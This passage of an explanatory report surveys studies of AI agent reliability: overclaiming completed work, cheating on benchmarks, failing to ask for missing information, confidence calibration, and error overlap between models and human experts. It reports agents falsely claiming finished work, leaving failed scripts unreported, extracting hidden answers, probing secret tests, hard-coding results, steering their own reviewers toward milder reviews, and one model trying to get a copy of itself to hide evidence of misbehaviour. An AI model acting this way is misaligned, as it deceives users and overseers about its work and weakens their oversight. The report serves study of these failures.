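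| Cheating on the measure | A program counts every filled date field as a success, so the agent enters the same date everywhere | Read the table or the code |
| Not asking for missing information | The manager wants contracts that expire "soon", and the agent assumes 90 days | Compare the result with the request |

The agent that mentioned only formatting issues had detected the unreadable scans, but the agent that assumed 90 days may not have detected that anything was missing. A firm could deal with the scans by requiring the agent to list every file it couldn't read, but that wouldn't help with a gap the agent never detected.

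### Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes all four behaviours except the failure to ask. He draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

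Another agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the agent reported only that the task was done. Greenblatt found the problem when he tried to use the machines. He also writes that he almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

Opus 4.6 was less likely than Opus 4.5 to leave tasks badly unfinished, but it cheated more. On some kinds of task, it cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt started giving the models harder work around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so the increase in cheating may be due to the harder tasks.

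He found these problems mainly on difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He suspects the cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training may reward a model for skipping the hardest parts without saying so. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were typically the ones where it was most likely to fail.

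Greenblatt also had other AI models review the work. They were fairly accurate in simple cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that a failed agent had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. Runs with cheating achieved less but looked better, so a good review was a poor sign of real progress.

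This is a problem for anyone who uses an AI grader to find errors. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them which kind of cheating to look for. The grader would probably also do better if it examined the files before reading the agent's report.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that by April 2027 these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both predictions concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, such as questions on which experts often disagree.

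This is one user's experience with unusual tasks. Greenblatt often lets agents work unsupervised for long periods on very hard projects, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming under close supervision. He gives few counts, so we can't tell from his account how common the behaviours are. Some people who replied to the post described similar trouble, such as a model that attributed a failing test to an older fault without checking. Others thought many of the failures could be honest mistakes, or compared them to employees hiding problems from their managers.

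### How often agents claim unfinished work is done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false claims of finished work directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In each of the five tasks in their test, OverclaimBench, an agent is told to review a set of files, such as a company's payment software or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say what its review covered. All the files fit into the model's context, the text it can process at once.

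A program listed the files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. An AI grader compared this list with the agent's report. The twelve models missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report either claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the missed files. The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

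| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Opus 5 claimed a complete review 75 times. It read every file in only 39 of all its runs, so at most 52% of those claims were true. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

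These tasks were feasible, so agents also overclaim on work well within their abilities. But each model's 100 runs cover only five tasks, and a different set of files could change the models' ranking.

An admission of failure seems much more trustworthy than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with run records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. With only 21 such reports, the true share of false admissions could still be as high as 13%.

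Some false claims are hard to find because the agent did edit the code, and a reviewer who only confirmed the edit would miss them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. In that study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent's work had achieved.

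### Cheating on the measure

METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard framework. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

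The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the model's limit. The cheating on these tasks fits Greenblatt's observation about hard tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

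OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

An agent can document its cheating and still mislead people who see only the score. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent had to search for the best way to modify an error-correcting code for quantum computers. Fei and colleagues found that its program returned a stored answer. The program ran a real search only if a particular setting was on, and the grading program never turned it on. The agent had explained this in a code comment.

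Fei and colleagues found exaggerated findings or hidden negative results in 78% of all runs, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found no significant reward hacking (cheating on the measure) in its two main runs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because at the 86% rate that Fei and colleagues found for the same model, two runs would both be free of such problems only about 2% of the time.

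A likelier reason the two studies disagree is that Fei and colleagues defined reward hacking more broadly. Their AI grader also had to find a minimum number of problems, and the agents in the two case studies narrowed their claims after criticism from AI reviewers. Some of Kirgis's collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking. If that had counted as reward hacking, the two studies would have disagreed less.

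### Whether agents ask for missing information

An agent can report its work honestly and still fail because it guessed something it should have asked about. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or obscured. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how short a stop has to be.

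The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, an AI model that supplied a missing piece of information when asked about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions on the database tasks without looking at the data, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

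In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: solved with full information | Database: solved when it had to ask | Database: gaps it asked about | Programming: solved with full information | Programming: solved when it had to ask | Programming: gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
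| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |

The drop in solved tasks overstates how often agents fail to ask about gaps, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent that asked about each of four gaps with a probability of 80% would fill all four only 41% of the time. The share of gaps that an agent asked about is a fairer measure, and on the programming tasks no model reached 40%.

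Asking about everything would not be a good solution, because a colleague who has to answer 50 questions might as well do the work. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of an agent's questions that were about a real gap. They combine it with recall, the share of gaps it asked about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%. On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest precision of the four models, and only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. Some of its other questions may have been sensible ones about things the researchers hadn't listed as gaps.

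The two GPT models rarely noticed that something was missing. Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that an AI grader categorised as "alignment", Opus 4.6 had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A user would have received no warning in either case, though Opus 4.6's reasoning in the run record could have provided one.

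### Whether stated confidence separates success from failure

After each task, a user can ask an agent how confident it is that it succeeded. Two properties determine how useful the answer is. *Calibration* is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, a perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures.

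Suppose Agent P and Agent Q each attempt the same ten tasks, and both complete six and fail four.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six completed tasks | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four failed tasks | 60% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 91% |
| Actual success rate | 60% | 60% |

Agent P is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find its four failures. Agent Q is badly calibrated, since it fails every task on which it reports 85% confidence. But a user who has learned to check every task below 90% will catch all four of its failures without checking any successes.

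An evaluator measures discrimination by comparing every completed task with every failed one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs here. The score is the share of pairs in which the completed task has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Agent Q scores 24 out of 24, or 1. All 24 of Agent P's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents rated their confidence after attempting τ-bench customer-service tasks and GAIA research tasks, which involve web searches and file handling. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

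Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA this hasn't made it easier to tell which results are wrong. Models were somewhat worse at both on GAIA's harder tasks, so their confidence is least informative where users need it most. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 with known errors. Including those tasks made the agents look more overconfident than they were, because a wrong answer key can mark an agent's answer as a failure even when its 95% confidence was justified.

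A combined score can hide poor discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, and subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. Agent P scores higher than Agent Q (0.76 versus 0.71), although only Agent Q's confidence shows which results to check.

### Apparent success or inability

Greenblatt's explanation is that training rewards apparent success. Another possible explanation is that agents often don't realise they have failed, because judging their own work is also beyond their abilities. Greenblatt is unsure how much each contributed to what he saw.

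The best evidence for his explanation is that agents often have the information they leave out. The agents in OverclaimBench had a record of every file they had opened. Opus 4.5 usually admitted that work was unfinished as soon as Greenblatt asked. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These incidents are hard to explain as a failure to notice something.

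Training can also change how agents ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question about missing information and a small penalty for each irrelevant one. After training, it asked better questions and solved more new tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks. These results show that the model could learn to ask, but they don't show that its earlier training had taught it to stay silent.

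The strongest evidence for inability also comes from the HiL-Bench tasks. On the database questions, 76% to 88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from false beliefs, and these models rarely noticed a gap. The weak discrimination on GAIA suggests that agents often can't tell their good results from their bad ones. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. This error is unlikely to have been an attempt to look successful, because it understated the model's progress. But the same report left out four cases in which the model's changes had made the results worse.

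An agent's admission of failure under questioning is limited evidence that it already knew, because the question may have suggested that something was wrong. Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for problems could lead it to assume there was one. A better test would be to ask the agent the same neutral question, such as which parts are finished, just before it writes its report, in both complete and incomplete runs. If the answers are accurate but the reports still claim that everything is finished, the agent had the information and left it out. If the answers are no better than guesses, it is more likely that the agent could not tell what was finished.

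That test wouldn't show where the habit came from. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one only on its reports and the other by checking the files as well. If Greenblatt is right, the copy graded only on its reports should overclaim more often on new tasks. Until someone runs such tests, inability seems a poor explanation for false claims about unread files, though it could plausibly explain why agents leave many questions unasked.

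### What system cards since April 2026 show

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the tests it ran on the model, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt was sceptical, partly because the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to earlier models'.

According to Smyth and colleagues, later system cards address the problem more directly. Anthropic now scores false claims of completion and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (other agents that do part of the work) without verifying them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

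These disclosures show that developers are looking for the behaviour, but not that it has become rarer. OverclaimBench can't show a change since Greenblatt's post either, because it doesn't include Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A fixed set of tasks could also give a false impression of improvement, because the tasks become easier for more capable models, and Greenblatt would expect fewer problems on easier tasks anyway. A fair test of his predictions in April 2027 would need new tasks that the models of that time only sometimes complete.

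## Whether AI systems and skilled people fail on the same cases

A firm that has a skilled person review an AI system's work relies on that person to get right the cases the system gets wrong. In an invented example, a radiologist misreads 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and the hospital is choosing between two models that also misread 100 each. These scores don't show how many of each model's errors are on X-rays the radiologist reads correctly.

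| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 880 | 810 |
| Only the radiologist wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Only the model wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 10 |

Both models are 90% accurate, but a radiologist who reviews their work can catch 90 of Model B's errors and only 20 of Model A's. Model B is also far more useful as a second reader of the radiologist's work. However, it creates more work, because someone has to settle at least 180 disagreements instead of 40.

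### The paired audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a model. Their audit has four steps:

1. A clinician records a diagnosis and a treatment plan without seeing the model's answer.
2. A fixed version of the model receives the same information about the patient.
3. Evaluators score both answers against a standard that they chose in advance.
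4. They put the case into one of four cells: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

The clinician has to go first because anyone who has seen the model's answer may adopt it. The evaluators then compare the shared errors with the number they would expect if the two sets of errors were unrelated:

ratio = s / (e × m)

Here e is the expert's error rate, m is the model's error rate, and s is the share of cases that both get wrong. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent. A higher ratio means the two fail together more often than they would by chance.

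Amoei and colleagues illustrate the calculation with made-up figures for 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8% of them, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times that.

The clinician is right in 90.5% of all cases but in only 60 of the 75 that the model gets wrong. If a hospital had the clinician review the model's answers, the review would therefore catch only 80% of the model's errors, even if the clinician never deferred to the model.

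Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit before the audit, such as a ratio of 1.2, and a stricter one for cases where an error could do serious harm. The example fails because the 95% confidence interval for shared errors, 0.9% to 2.5%, is entirely above the limit of about 0.86%. Showing that a model meets the limit takes many more cases. At these error rates, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts establish the correct diagnosis in that many cases.

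The audit needs fewer cases when errors are common, as they are near the limit of a system's abilities. If the expert and the model each failed 40% of the time, they would share about 160 errors in 1,000 cases by chance alone, instead of 7, so the ratio would be far more precise.

The proposal is still a plan. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-cell table comparing unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. The available evidence comes from studies that gave people and models the same test cases.

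### Research ideas judged by editors and by trained models

One of these studies, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), reports all four cells. The researchers reduced 120 recent management papers to short pitches, each giving the paper's research question and theory. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Two small language models, trained on 4,479 other pitches labelled with the journal's tier, did the same task, and the researchers averaged their predictions.

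Each pitch received about three expert ratings, and the researchers took the most common one as the experts' answer. That left 89 pitches without a tie:

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The experts were wrong on 52 of the 89 pitches and the models on 33. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on about 19.3 pitches (52 × 33 / 89). Both were wrong on 20, which is 1.04 times the expected number.

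Gong and colleagues point out that someone who always knew whether to believe the experts or the models would be right on 77.5% of the pitches, compared with 63% for the models alone. They take this as a sign that the experts and the models complement each other. But independent errors would give almost the same figure, 78%, so the models were not especially accurate on the pitches that experts misjudged. Nobody has a rule for deciding which to believe, either.

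The ratio is also very uncertain because there are only 89 pitches. Allowing for chance in the number of shared errors gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true overlap could be well below or well above what we would expect if the errors were independent.

Experts who rated the same pitch agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.05), which suggests that many of their errors were close to random. Random errors overlap with the models' errors only about as often as chance predicts, which may explain why the ratio is so close to 1. A panel with more ratings per pitch might share more or fewer errors with the models.

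The result also applies only to specially trained models. Eleven general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 31% on the full set of pitches, where guessing would give 25%. Six of them never put a pitch in the lowest tier, so they were wrong about all 30 pitches that belonged there. The general models' overlap with the experts could be quite different. A "right" answer is one that matches the journal's tier, which is a rough measure of how good an idea is.

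### Physicians and models on 2,133 medical cases

A much larger study found clear overlap. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

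The average physician's list left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases. Individual models left it out in 34% to 54%. When a model missed it, a physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time. Zöller and colleagues emphasise this figure because it means a single physician can improve on a model that is more accurate overall.

The same figure also shows that physicians and models tended to miss the same cases. If their errors were independent, physicians would have missed 49% of the cases that a model missed, the same share they missed overall. They missed 62% to 70% of them, so shared misses were 1.3 to 1.4 times as common as chance would predict.

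These ratios look lower than the 2.1 in the made-up hospital example, but ratios from groups with different error rates aren't comparable. The share of cases that both get wrong can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger one. That ceiling is 10.5 in the hospital example and only about 2 for the medical cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend reporting a correlation coefficient as well, and the usual one for results that are either right or wrong is:

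φ = (s − e × m) / √(e(1 − e) × m(1 − m))

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the expert and the model are wrong on exactly the same cases.

| | Hospital example (made up) | Research pitches | Medical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert error rate | 9.5% | 58% | 49% |
| Model error rate | 7.5% | 37% | 34% to 54% |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 0.71% | 21.7% | 17% to 26% |
| Actual shared errors | 1.5% | 22.5% | 24% to 33% |
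| Ratio | 2.1 | 1.04 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Correlation (φ) | 0.10 | 0.03 | about 0.3 |

The physicians and models had the strongest overlap of the three when measured by correlation. An evaluator who reports only the ratio could easily conclude the opposite.

Zöller and colleagues also combined the answers of five physicians at a time. These groups missed 22% of all cases but 35% to 45% of the cases that a model had missed, 1.6 to 2 times the rate expected by chance. Combining answers removes many of the slips that one physician makes and others don't. The remaining misses are mostly in cases that physicians in general find hard, and the models tended to do poorly on those too. A group of physicians still caught more of a model's errors than one physician did, because the group was more accurate.

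Other fields show the same effect of difficulty. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 mammography study in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others for any person or system, so even those that work in very different ways will share some errors.

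But people and AI systems can fail on the same case and give different wrong answers. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same diagnosis less often than they did overall. The hospital can see that something needs checking when the two diagnoses differ, but a shared wrong diagnosis looks like confirmation.

Three features of the study limit how far its percentages apply elsewhere. Physicians could submit a single diagnosis while the models had to give five, which makes physicians' misses look more common. The platform's editors may have left out very easy and very rare cases. The models are also old, so the overlap could differ in size for current ones.

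For research and office work, evaluators could fill in the same four cells if they recorded which tasks people failed. METR's data come fairly close, because professionals and agents attempted many of the same software tasks. Most published comparisons give only an average for each side, or a judgment of which of two finished pieces of work is better.

### How far models share errors with one another

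Having a model check another model's work is far cheaper than having an expert do it, but it only works if the two models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

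| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between the two models.

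More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace. Using another developer's model to check a model's work may therefore prevent fewer shared errors than people expect, especially if both models are among the best available.

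The random baseline probably makes the agreement look somewhat more surprising than it is, because wrong options aren't equally tempting and a good distractor will attract both people and models. Wrong answer keys could have a similar effect, because accurate models will all choose the correct answer and be marked as making the same error. This could explain part of the rise in agreement as models become more accurate, although Kim and colleagues did not measure how much.

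Other studies have since found shared errors on harder tasks. In the medical cases, models agreed with one another on wrong diagnoses more often than they agreed with physicians. Gong and colleagues trained four models on the same management pitches. All four chose the same tier for 51 of the 120 pitches, and they were wrong about 15 of those 51. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about 4 of the 120, even counting pitches where they chose different wrong tiers. The shared training data presumably explains part of this, but the models' agreement was clearly much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

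### Using one model to check another

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and gets 20 wrong. A second model with the same accuracy checks the work by answering every question itself and approving the answers that match its own. If the models' errors were independent and random, the checker would be wrong on 4 of the 20 questions and would choose the same wrong option on one or two of them, so it would catch the other 18 or 19 errors.

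Now suppose the same questions are hard for both models, so the checker is wrong on 12 of the 20. If it gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those 12, as the models on HELM did on average, it will approve about 7 errors. The 12 is an assumption, because Kim and colleagues report which wrong answers models share, not how often they miss the same question.

One test of AI graders used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Every grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

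An AI grader used to look for error concentration misses the errors it shares with the system, so a real cluster can look small or disappear. In the shop-sales example, a grader that also reads the dates as month first may find nothing wrong with the agent's code.

A check that doesn't rely on the grader's judgment avoids much of this. A program that counts the rows before and after loading will report the missing ones regardless of how either model handles dates. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each grader's marks with known answers, separately for every model it grades. Evaluators can do the same for open-ended work by having experts judge a sample of the results, including some that the grader approved.

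### How people and models lose their independence

The paired audit measures errors before the expert and the model have influenced each other. In daily use, each usually sees the other's answer.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses with them. One group saw the model's analysis from the start. Physicians in the other group wrote down three possible diagnoses first, then gave them to the model along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case by itself before considering the physician's answer.

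Some of the conversations suggested that the physicians' answers were influencing the model's, so the researchers examined 29 cases in which the model answered first and 29 in which it answered second. They compared the model's five diagnoses with the three that physicians had first written down without its help. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Its recommended next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first.

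A physician who shares a diagnosis with a model before asking for a second opinion may mostly get the same diagnosis back. The analysis that suggests this was not planned in advance and did not separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many errors the model repeated. Physicians' final scores averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a significant difference, and both groups did better than physicians without AI (75%). These averages don't show whether the model still catches a physician's mistakes.

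People also adopt a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had put serious mistakes into some of the other group's. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model.

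Amoei and colleagues report that, despite the course, physicians who received wrong advice were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate than those who received correct advice. Part of this gap may reflect how much correct advice helps, and the trial cannot show how the physicians would have done with no advice.

A study of radiologists also compared wrong advice with correct advice, and found larger drops in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

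Those experiments planted errors on purpose, so they don't measure how often AI advice is wrong. When errors aren't planted, people usually gain more from the advice than they lose. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. They rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so clinicians evidently lost more accuracy by not using good advice than by following bad advice.

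*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports a similar balance for an image-reading system. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. But the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them, so they had few chances to be misled. When a clinician had started out right and the AI was wrong, the clinician's final answer was wrong at least a quarter of the time, so making their own diagnosis first evidently didn't protect them completely.

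Amoei and colleagues still recommend that clinicians record their own judgment in every case before they see the model's. To keep the model's judgment independent too, a hospital would have to withhold the clinician's answer from it, because an instruction to ignore that answer did not work in the trial with GPT-4. When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would have a second clinician judge the case independently. They warn against treating agreement as a goal, because the two may agree on a wrong answer.

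They also recommend repeating the audit whenever the model changes substantially, since a more accurate model can complement a clinician less well. In their made-up example, the model was wrong in 7.5% of cases, and both the model and the clinician were wrong in 1.5%. Suppose an update lowers the model's error rate to 5%, but only by removing errors the clinician would have caught. The clinician would then catch 70% of the model's errors instead of 80%, and both would still be wrong in 1.5% of cases.

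## How AI errors differ in kind and size from those of skilled people

A paired audit shows how often a clinician and a model fail on the same cases, but not how bad their errors are or what causes them. A model that is wrong as often as a clinician may still do more harm if its errors are larger or harder to notice. Only a few studies have compared people and AI systems closely enough to show such differences.

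### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison of their errors, the AI and the people need the same task, information, time and grader. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also recommends the same instructions, response format and tools. The people, like the AI, should be working near the limit of their abilities. If evaluators compare a model's errors on audits it gets right half the time with an accountant's errors on audits the accountant almost never gets wrong, the accountant's errors will mostly be slips, such as swapped digits, and the model's will mostly be errors of judgment. That difference could come entirely from how hard the audits were for each of them.

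Most of the studies described so far fall well short of this standard, and some, such as SDABench and AutoResearchEval, had no human group at all. Describing models' errors with labels made for human errors can make this gap easy to overlook. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) sorted models' errors with a list adapted from one for doctors. The models sometimes settled on a diagnosis too early or clung to their first idea, as doctors do, but we can't tell from the labels whether doctors would make these errors as often on the same cases.

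*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came close to a fair comparison. In it, 24 experts and 20 models designed experiments for eight problems in AI research. The same AI coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Both sides had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours in total, and a program scored the results.

The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best expert attempt on each task but averaged six runs of each model. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test measures how efficiently experiments lead to a good score, so it doesn't show whether experts and models make different errors along the way.

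### Twenty scripts and a statistics competition

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, directly compared the size of errors. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Each entrant had to write one script to analyse 7,700 datasets that the entrant had not seen. The script had to estimate how much a treatment had changed an outcome when the people treated had not been chosen at random. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the correct answers.

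Nine entries came from teams of statisticians with PhDs, and the organisers later added nine that combined features of the best methods. Perrett and colleagues had the model write 20 scripts independently. They measured each script's accuracy by its root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( (1/7,700) × Σ ((estimate − true effect) / σ)² )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in each dataset, so all the errors are on the same scale. Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8σ large.

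| Result | Scripts by the model |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| About as accurate as mid-ranked competition entries | 8 |
| Less accurate, but not extreme | 4 |
| Extreme errors | 5 |

The model's five extreme scripts had root mean square errors (RMSEs) of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion. Even after Perrett and colleagues left out the two largest values, the RMSEs of the model's scripts that ran had a standard deviation of 709, compared with 0.029 for the experts. None of the model's scripts matched the best competition entries.

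The extreme errors all came from scripts in which the model had written the statistical method itself. Five of the nine such scripts that ran failed badly, while all eight that used an existing software package for their main method were reasonably accurate. If the failures had been unrelated to the approach, all five would have fallen in the first group only about 2% of the time. The causes included weighting the data incorrectly and ignoring information in the instructions about the datasets.

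The smallest of the five errors may be the most dangerous, because a manager might accept the results even though a statistician would find them implausible. The script that produced them had an RMSE of about 3 and underestimated the effects by 2.8 standard deviations on average, so it was wrong in much the same way on most datasets. Anyone who saw an effect of several billion standard deviations, by contrast, would know that something was wrong.

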